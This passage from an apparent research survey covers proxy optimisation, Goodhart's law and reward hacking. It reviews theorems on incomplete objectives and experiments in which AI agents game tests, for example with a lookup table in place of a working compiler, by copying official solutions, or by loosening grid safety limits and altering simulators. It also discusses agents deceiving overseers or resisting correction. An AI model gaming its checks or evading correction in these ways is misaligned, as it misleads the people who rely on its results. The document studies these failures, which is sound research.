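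Utility stops at 14.1 here because of the floor at zero. A smaller example from the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows the effect of lower floors. Utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. An agent that maximises happiness alone pushes beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total is −5.7. At a floor of −100, the total is −95.7. Cutting beauty from 0 to −100 adds less than a tenth of a point of happiness, but the agent does it anyway because its objective doesn't include beauty.

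Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage of this kind, if the floors are low enough. For each level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this, given some technical conditions.

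Neth has two objections to this condition. First, it doesn't guarantee harm, because real floors may not be low. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and the floor is 0, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Second, the condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm under those functions too.

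Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. The platform satisfies it because it started with a total of 18, and the highest total it could reach with no community well-being is 17.3. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, the same optimisation would have left people better off. Whether an incomplete proxy does harm therefore depends partly on how much people already have of the things it omits.

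### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to leave less out of the objective, and Marklund and colleagues ask how much information that would take. In their model, an outcome is something like a complete history of future observations, and the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them.

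The safety threshold introduced earlier lies between two baselines. The upper one, the *contemporary value*, is what the untrained robot achieves on average. The lower one, the *primordial value*, is what a very capable agent achieves on average by pursuing an unrelated goal. The paper focuses on cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. In these cases, random behaviour is fairly safe because an agent needs competence to rearrange the world.

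One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. Suppose its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designer could forbid both tricks after thinking of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

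Their first theorem puts a lower bound on the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(threshold ‖ primordial term)

Here a is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, that an agent trying to produce that outcome would succeed. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

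A toy version in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe. The proxy ranks the outcomes, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one it can attain. If one outcome in a billion is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, the agent will typically go about a billion places down the list. The outcomes in roughly the first billion places must therefore be safe often enough to meet the threshold, and making each of them more likely to be safe than a random outcome takes information.

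Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial term is 0.01. Each place on the list must then hold a safe outcome half of the time, instead of 1% of the time. In bits, this costs

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33

per place. With an attainability of one in a billion, the total is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a great deal to write by hand, but small compared with the text that developers use to train language models.

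Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bound counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. Picking one out takes less than 7 bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe, and the number of bits grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. If the primordial term is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the total rises from 290 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes. Picking out a single safe outcome would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion.

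Such rarity isn't absurd, since almost every possible terabyte of data is noise that doesn't describe a world with people in it. But a designer could rule out the noise with a short instruction. The theorem's assumptions about rewards exclude short instructions.

### What the theorem's assumptions contribute

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that people hate one blackout would give no information about whether they would hate one that started a second later. Real preferences have patterns, and a proxy that captures a pattern covers a vast number of outcomes.

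Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole group. They argue that a group need not be more attainable than a single outcome, because its outcomes might all be attainable or all unattainable.

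At the other extreme, a group contains a billion outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the rest. An agent that can reliably produce any attainable outcome could then reach at least one of them 63% of the time. If that is the most attainable group, the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to under 4. Real groups, such as all the histories in which the lights stay on, presumably lie between these extremes, and the estimate of how much a designer must specify depends almost entirely on where they lie.

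The large number also depends on the designer knowing nothing about which outcomes are attainable. In the toy version, a designer who knew which were attainable could put one safe, attainable outcome at the top of the list and ignore the rest. The list would also be unnecessary if the agent could bring about any outcome, because *a* would then be 1 and the bound would be 2.3 bits. Real designers know something about what is attainable, but not everything. People's wishes have also developed around what is possible, whereas the theorem treats wishes and possibilities as independent.

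The theorem therefore proves that fixed objectives are very hard to specify when preferences have little pattern and the designer knows little about what can happen. It is much weaker evidence about electricity grids, where engineers know a lot about both the preferences and the possible outcomes.

### A little pressure on a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. The agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from this baseline. This is the earlier KL penalty with λ = 1/β, so a higher λ means more pressure.

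Suppose some of the starting policies may be better than others. Then, for any limit on how much information the proxy contains, however tight, there is a proxy within the limit and a λ above zero that together give more than the contemporary value. The reason is similar to that for the bell-curve case in the previous section. For very small λ, the change in expected true reward is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true reward among the starting policies, so a proxy with even a slight positive covariance helps at first.

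This is an existence result, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular proxy is one of the helpful ones, how large λ can safely be, or whether the gain is big enough to matter. Marklund and colleagues describe the law as one about limited capabilities, but in this report's terms it is about limited pressure, because the agent in the proof still has full knowledge of the world.

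### Values that are almost right

The idea that nearly correct values can lead to a worthless future is called the *fragility of value*, after a 2009 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that has every human value except boredom, and so might fill the future with repetitions of one good experience. Cross and colleagues try to turn this idea into theorems.

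They define an *optimizer* as any rule that takes a starting distribution over states, a set of values and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states with values arbitrarily close to the maximum. The e^(kv) rule in the railway example is an optimizer. Values count as catastrophic only if every optimizer ends up at the worst human value from every starting distribution that gives all states some probability.

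Suppose the developers can guarantee that the agent's values match people's on all but a small fraction of states. The railway junction has only four states, so the agent that valued the crash at 1.0 disagreed with people about one of them, or 25%. A junction with 20 two-way switches has about a million configurations, and a mistake about one of them would be enough to make the agent prefer a crash. If people consider no state perfect, only a guarantee of complete agreement rules out catastrophic values.

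The requirement is looser if people do give some states the top score of 1. An agent that wrongly scores a disaster at 1 may still score those states at 1 too, and so might choose one of them instead. For its values to be catastrophic, the agent must be wrong about every state people score at 1, as well as about the disaster, provided people use at least three different scores. In this model, the more states people would be fully satisfied with, the more mistakes an agent must make for its values to be catastrophic.

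In worlds that vary continuously, the developers sample states at random and check that the agent's values are seldom wrong by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass this test however strict it is. They start with the human values and add a thin spike that gives the worst state the top score. They lower any other scores near the top by less than the tolerance, so that the spike is the only maximum, and add an equally thin downward spike elsewhere to keep the scale running from 0 to 1. They make both spikes thin enough for the values to pass the test.

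If the upward spike takes up a thousandth of the space, 1,000 random checks have a 37% chance of missing it. But a thin spike is also hard for an optimizer to find by random search. If it takes up one part in a trillion, the optimizer must search about a trillion random states to have a good chance of landing on it, and moving nearly all the probability there means a KL divergence of about 28. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theorem because k goes to infinity. In practice, the danger is greatest when the agent searches far more states than its testers did, or can work out from its own values where the spike must be.

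The problem would disappear if the agent's values were guaranteed to be within 0.05 of people's at *every* state, because the state it liked best could then be at most 0.1 worse, by human standards, than the best available. Fragility in this model therefore comes from rare, large errors rather than small errors everywhere. Nobody can establish such a guarantee by sampling, because one large error at an unsampled state would break it.

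### Including everything, with the wrong weights

In Yudkowsky's boredom example and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent's objective omits something people value. Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that values every attribute people value, but trades them off differently. They prove that if the possible states are bounded, some such agent will go to the worst point on the *trade-off frontier*, which is the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls.

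The paper's example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, the agent will give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

In Neth's example, giving beauty a small weight is much better than giving it none. An agent that values beauty at 1% of the value of happiness stops lowering beauty at about −2.3, for a total of 2.0. That is far below the best total of 6.6, but the result is the same whether the floor is −10 or −100. Smaller weights let beauty fall further, and the theorem allows any weights, so it describes the worst case rather than a typical one.

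Staying on the frontier also limits the damage, because the agent never wastes resources that could have improved something. The worst point on the frontier is the worst state of all only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, such as a tilted diamond where the corner people like least also has the most of some attribute. Cross and colleagues themselves call this "not terribly natural".

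### Whether real systems would have such values

These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass a test, but they don't establish how often training produces such values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked example as unnatural. Assuming that training favours simple values would not be enough to estimate the frequency, because the measure of simplicity depends on a choice of programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine), and that choice can make the probability of any given set of values as large or as small as one likes. To make a useful estimate, we would need to know what kind of simplicity real training favours.

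A bias towards simplicity might not help in any case. A commenter on *IABIED Book Review*, a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that misaligned systems needn't be more complicated than aligned ones. The simplest values that fit the training data may not be the ones the engineers intended. If so, the absence of strange spikes is little reassurance. The objection is reasonable, but it too is a claim about what training tends to produce, which the theorems can't settle.

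The theorems also assume that the agent maximises something. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a reward when people use it, although it might behave as if it were. They leave for future work the question of when such systems are safe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts most of the fragility argument but rejects the conclusion that AI systems need perfect values. Carlsmith grants that a world optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be roughly worthless to humans, and that current methods can't give an AI exactly the right goals. But Carlsmith argues that developers don't need an AI they would trust to optimise the whole future. They could build one that follows instructions and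 refuses to seize power, which depends mainly on its motives about *actions*, such as a motive not to deceive people or resist shutdown.

Carlsmith expects motives of this kind to tolerate more error, because they only need to work in the situations the system actually meets. An image classifier can be useful even though it makes some mistakes no human would make. Similarly, an AI could have a strange concept of obedience and still refuse every dangerous option it has in practice.

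One reply is that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise some consistent goal, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it where it began but with less money. Carlsmith doubts that this rules out motives that concern the agent's own actions. An agent that refuses to lie now, even if this means it will tell five lies later, isn't minimising lies over time, but its preferences at any one moment can still be consistent. Inconsistency over time may also do the agent too little harm to put much pressure on it to change.

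Carlsmith accepts a more serious difficulty, which is that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results. If a company tells an AI to make money without breaking the law, the prohibition gets in the way of profit, and a strong optimiser may find a harmful method that the prohibition doesn't cover. Carlsmith therefore also wants to limit the dangerous options available to the system, and still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives.

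The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone will build, on purpose or by accident, an agent that optimises a fixed long-term goal as far as possible than about whether value is fragile. The theorems about infinite optimisation pressure provide little evidence that other agents would cause harm.

### Correcting the objective along the way

In the models so far, the bad state lasts because nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent keeps the platform in its final state because its proxy never changes. In their model, the result improves when people can revise the proxy at regular intervals.

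Their method uses the *sensitivity* of each attribute, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the platform example, revenue and engagement are twice as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so a proxy of only those two is right at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. More generally, designers can put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, run the agent briefly, and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility then rises at each step if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the proxy instead contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves all the others unchanged, the process reaches the best possible state.

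Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that they used a proxy because this was difficult. A less demanding method is to stop the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether utility is rising or falling. This method doesn't guarantee the best state or even an improvement, and it assumes that the agent will let people switch it off.

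Marklund and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that their proxy is fixed in advance. They agree that an agent should keep learning what people want. It can learn from feedback the designer gives after seeing what it does, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from the world itself. Their theorem doesn't cover continual learning, and they leave open whether it prevents catastrophe.

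Continual learning might also just replace one proxy with another. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that an agent which learns from human feedback indefinitely is in effect maximising long-term human approval. The agent could raise that approval by deceiving the people who give it. Correction works as a restoring force only if people can still notice the damage and the agent doesn't gain from preventing the correction.

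### What a model would need to test the extinction claim

Kovarik and colleagues are mainly interested in a more extreme claim, which they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". The claim is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. It is weak because it leaves open how much optimisation this would take and whether any real system could achieve it. They ask what a model would have to contain to test the usual argument for the claim, and take no position on whether the claim is true.

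The argument has four steps. Any specification of human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them. Finally, restrictions won't hold a powerful enough agent, which could act through other people, copy itself, remove the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

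Each step requires something of the model:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements. If the agent simply has an action labelled "harm", the model can't show why harm is hard to define.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost everything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The model must include at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents to manipulate, self-copying, restrictions that are themselves part of the world, or processes that the designer doesn't know about.

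The model's designers must also have tried to represent reality, and a rigorous proof is possible only if experts can work out nearly optimal strategies within the model. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can get many details wrong and still help settle that question, but it must include the Moon's motion.

The models in this section don't meet these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes are basic quantities, and the railway agent has only two switches to set. Marklund and colleagues' framework is abstract enough to include a world with all the required features, but their theorem assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave people with almost nothing, which the second and third steps are meant to establish.

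A model that met every condition might be too complicated to analyse, and experiments might require building the dangerous systems. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the risk, if it exists, could be undetectable with current scientific methods. They also accept that simpler models of the separate steps could be informative. A model of the fourth step would be especially useful for judging persistence, because it would have to include an agent that resists correction and people trying to correct it.

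## How proxy and true performance diverge as AI systems are optimised harder

The theorems leave open how often real training does harm and how large the harm is. Experiments can measure both if there is an independent way to score the true goal. Experimenters can vary the pressure on a fixed proxy, for example by training for longer or searching more candidate answers. They can also vary the model's capability or the proxy's quality. We wouldn't expect these three changes to have the same effect on true performance.

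A new AI model is usually larger than its predecessor and has had more training against better graders. If it games its tests more or less often, we can't tell from that alone which of the three changes was responsible.

### A fixed reward model under rising pressure

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model and treated its scores as the true goal. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

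They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the gold score so that the starting model averaged 0. For best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the results fitted the curve

gold score = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning they fitted

gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here, a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values of a and b.

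Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 0 at d = 10, and is negative after that, meaning the answers are worse than the starting model's. Reaching d = 5 would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers, whereas Gao and colleagues' largest search, with 60,000 answers, reached a d of about 3.2. But their real proxies were often bad enough for the gold score to peak and fall within the range they tested.

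The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and returns to 0 when d is about 12.2. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between methods.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after all the results were known. Under both formulas the score eventually falls without limit, but nobody has tested them that far. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, which the models they tested could not do.

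Proxy reward models gave higher gold scores when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same d for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

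Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that using k proxies in turn, each trained on fresh comparisons, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same and the distances are additive. In the reinforcement learning example, using one proxy up to d = 12.2 leaves the score at 0, while using four in turn would leave it at 6.8. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that accurate comparisons remain available.

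*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves too, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so their exact shape is uncertain.

The gold score at the peak depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their derivation, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. If data is the limiting factor, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Under this law, K should grow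 in step with log M, so 500 times as much data justifies about 6 more units of KL divergence. The predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments well, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost equally well.

### Sudden drops

The gold scores in these experiments changed gradually. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found sudden drops in true performance in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. True reward fell for five of the proxies, and the drop was abrupt for four of those five.

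In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars altogether. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the cars on the ramp were stuck. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

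Pan and colleagues attribute the drops to growing "optimization power", which they define to include network size, training steps, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. The term combines optimisation pressure with capability, which didn't always have the same effect. One Atari proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. The paper's overview lists it as harmless, apparently because it did no damage as the networks grew, but as training on it continued, the true reward rose and then fell. With another Atari proxy, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks typically also scored more points in the game.

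### Why training can turn against the goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each behaviour is then a point in space, and the achievable behaviours form a solid with flat sides. The true reward increases steadily in one direction and the proxy in another. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it reaches the solid's boundary, then turns and follows the boundary.

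A walk across a field works the same way. Suppose a walker wants to go as far as possible in a direction 60° east of north, but the proxy rewards only progress north. At first, each step north brings half a step of real progress. Then the walker meets a fence running from south-east to north-west. The only way to get further north is to follow the fence north-west, where each step gains 0.71 steps north but loses 0.26 steps of real progress. The angle between the proxy and the goal hasn't changed, but real progress now falls because the fence blocks the route that improved both.

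This leads to a rule for stopping early. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once a step makes less than sin θ times the proxy progress of an unobstructed step. For 60° this fraction is 0.87, so the walker stops at the fence, where a step would make only 0.71 times the unobstructed progress. Before that point, performance on any true goal within 60° of the proxy cannot fall.

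However, the rule can stop the walker too early. If the fence ran north-east instead, a step along it would still gain 0.71 steps north, so the walker would stop there too, even though each further step would bring 0.97 steps of real progress. The rule gives the same result for both fences because it uses only the proxy and the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds and randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward began to fall at some point as pressure rose, counting drops of any size. A decline was therefore far from universal, even with unlimited pressure on a wrong proxy, though because the rewards were random, the figure is not an estimate for real AI systems. Early stopping prevented every drop, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It is guaranteed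 to prevent drops only if developers set an upper limit on the angle that is not too low. They could estimate the angle by having experts score some behaviour.

### The same coding model, searching for longer

Experiments on programming separate optimisation pressure from capability more clearly, because a search program can draw more and more attempts from the same model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, without adding any requirements. The paper measures hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

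Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller. For each tenfold increase in program size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points, with a lot of variation between tasks.

More search with the same model did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent also produced a program that compiled nothing and instead used a 2,900-line lookup table of results, which the agent had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program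 used only the visible score, so it selected the lookup table and discarded the genuine compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models therefore do better partly because they write better programs. This brings users closer to what they want, but it is weak evidence about whether a stronger model would refrain from using an exploit it had found.

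Improving the proxy had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked a signal to guide it, and can widen the gap when the work is too difficult for it.

### Larger models and better rewards

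Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied capability and proxy quality in one experiment. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. An *outcome-only* reward scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, while an *answer-aware* reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which outputs showed reward hacking, and whether each output was better or worse than the one the trained model gave before reinforcement learning.

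| Parameters | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward | Outputs made worse, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but even at 32 billion parameters, training on the outcome-only reward made 54.9% of outputs worse and lowered average quality by 0.64 on a ten-point scale. Training on the answer-aware reward raised average quality by 0.22. The smallest model trained on the answer-aware reward also hacked less than the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the outcome-only reward, which was more than twice its size.

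Making a reward more elaborate can increase hacking. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for mentioning visible evidence, using keywords to check for it, hacking rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. In a separate task about charts, they had a model judge the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the drop to the more reliable checker, though the task had also changed.

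The benefit of scale also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that rewarded only one exact refusal sentence, the hacking rate stayed at 67–68% across model sizes under one algorithm. Under another, it fell from 67% at 2 billion parameters to 46% at 8 billion. All these results come from one family of models, which also includes the judge.

In other experiments, larger models hacked more. In the training environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain size, and the rate rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 65% at 14 billion. These results are compatible with Yao and colleagues' because capability helps a model both do the intended task and find exploits. Refusing every question takes almost no skill, so even the smallest Qwen model could do it, and larger ones probably benefited mainly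 from answering better. A larger model may be the first to find an exploit that is hard to find.

More reinforcement learning usually made models exploit their instructions more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, in eight settings. In one setting, a model could reach its sales quota by recording invalid sales. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

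The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites another comparison, which found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. But such training raises capability as well as optimisation pressure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to cheat. Letting models reason for longer, without further training, had a weaker effect. All six models they compared cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

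### Measurements on frontier models

Hacking by the leading models has both risen and fallen in 2026. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a task. They counted a violation only if the record contained evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut to get credit. On SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, violations often involved copying the official solution from the project's saved history.

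The share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Little of the decline comes from models failing tasks they would once have passed by cheating, which removes those tasks from the count. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%.

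Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They did not hold access to the internet or the saved history constant, so some of the newer models may have had fewer opportunities to hack. Differences in access could also have contributed to the rise. Still, the sequence is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models hack more.

In a separate evaluation, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted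 as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Measured hacking rates also depend heavily on the test, so an average across tests reflects the choice of tasks as much as the models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the same four models hacked 78–100% of tasks on one benchmark, where no honest solution could pass, and at most 2% on another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57% of judgements on the submitted solutions found hacking. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked a set of competition mathematics problems, but most runs on another task drew a warning.

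This makes general verdicts on a company's models unreliable. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty coding tasks and concluded, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that earlier reports of hacking by Anthropic's Claude models no longer applied to recent ones. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that the same model, at its highest setting, had looked up a published solution in 57% of 731 runs.

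### How serious the failures are

These experiments support selection and, in a limited sense, harm. Optimising harder for a fixed, flawed proxy can leave people with worse results than optimising moderately, and sometimes worse than not optimising at all. Greater capability more often reduces measured hacking, except where it lets a model use exploits it previously couldn't.

The harm is almost always far from catastrophic. The lookup-table compiler scored the minimum on the hidden tests, the kind of collapse Majka and El-Mhamdi call strong Goodhart, but the only harm was one useless program in a benchmark. The stakes were low partly because researchers kept them low. An equally bad result could do much more damage in a system that runs a hospital or a power grid, and we can't learn from simulated tasks how often people would let such a system operate unchecked.

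People could also undo the failures. The genuine compiler was still in the search program's records after the lookup table had won. Luo and colleagues repaired three benchmark tasks by removing access to the solutions, then ran agents on them again. One repair initially left a second copy of the protected material in place, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed that copy, no agent reached the material, and one attempt produced a legitimate solution. In another task, three models had reconstructed a robot's design by downloading it. With the internet blocked, they succeeded legitimately in one of nine attempts.

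## Whether reward-seeking spreads and persists in trained models

An exploit that depends on a flaw in one test disappears when someone fixes the test. Reward-seeking would be harder to remove, because a model would carry the habit of pursuing its grade from one task to the next. Reward-seeking would count as persistent if further training strengthened it or failed to remove it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a reward-seeker can behave well, without hacking its rewards, as long as it expects good behaviour to earn a high grade.

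### Why training might favour it

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, so any trait that goes along with high scores tends to spread. Suppose a model tries to work out what its grader wants in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of r₁, and the rest earn r₀. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, then gives the trait's growth as

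dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Reward-seeking spreads whenever it brings more reward than the alternatives, however small the advantage. It spreads slowly while it is rare, because training has few examples to reinforce. With an advantage of 0.1, its share, p, rises about 25 times faster at 50% than at 1%.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring how different parts of training make a trait more or less common. People have mostly discussed this question informally. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

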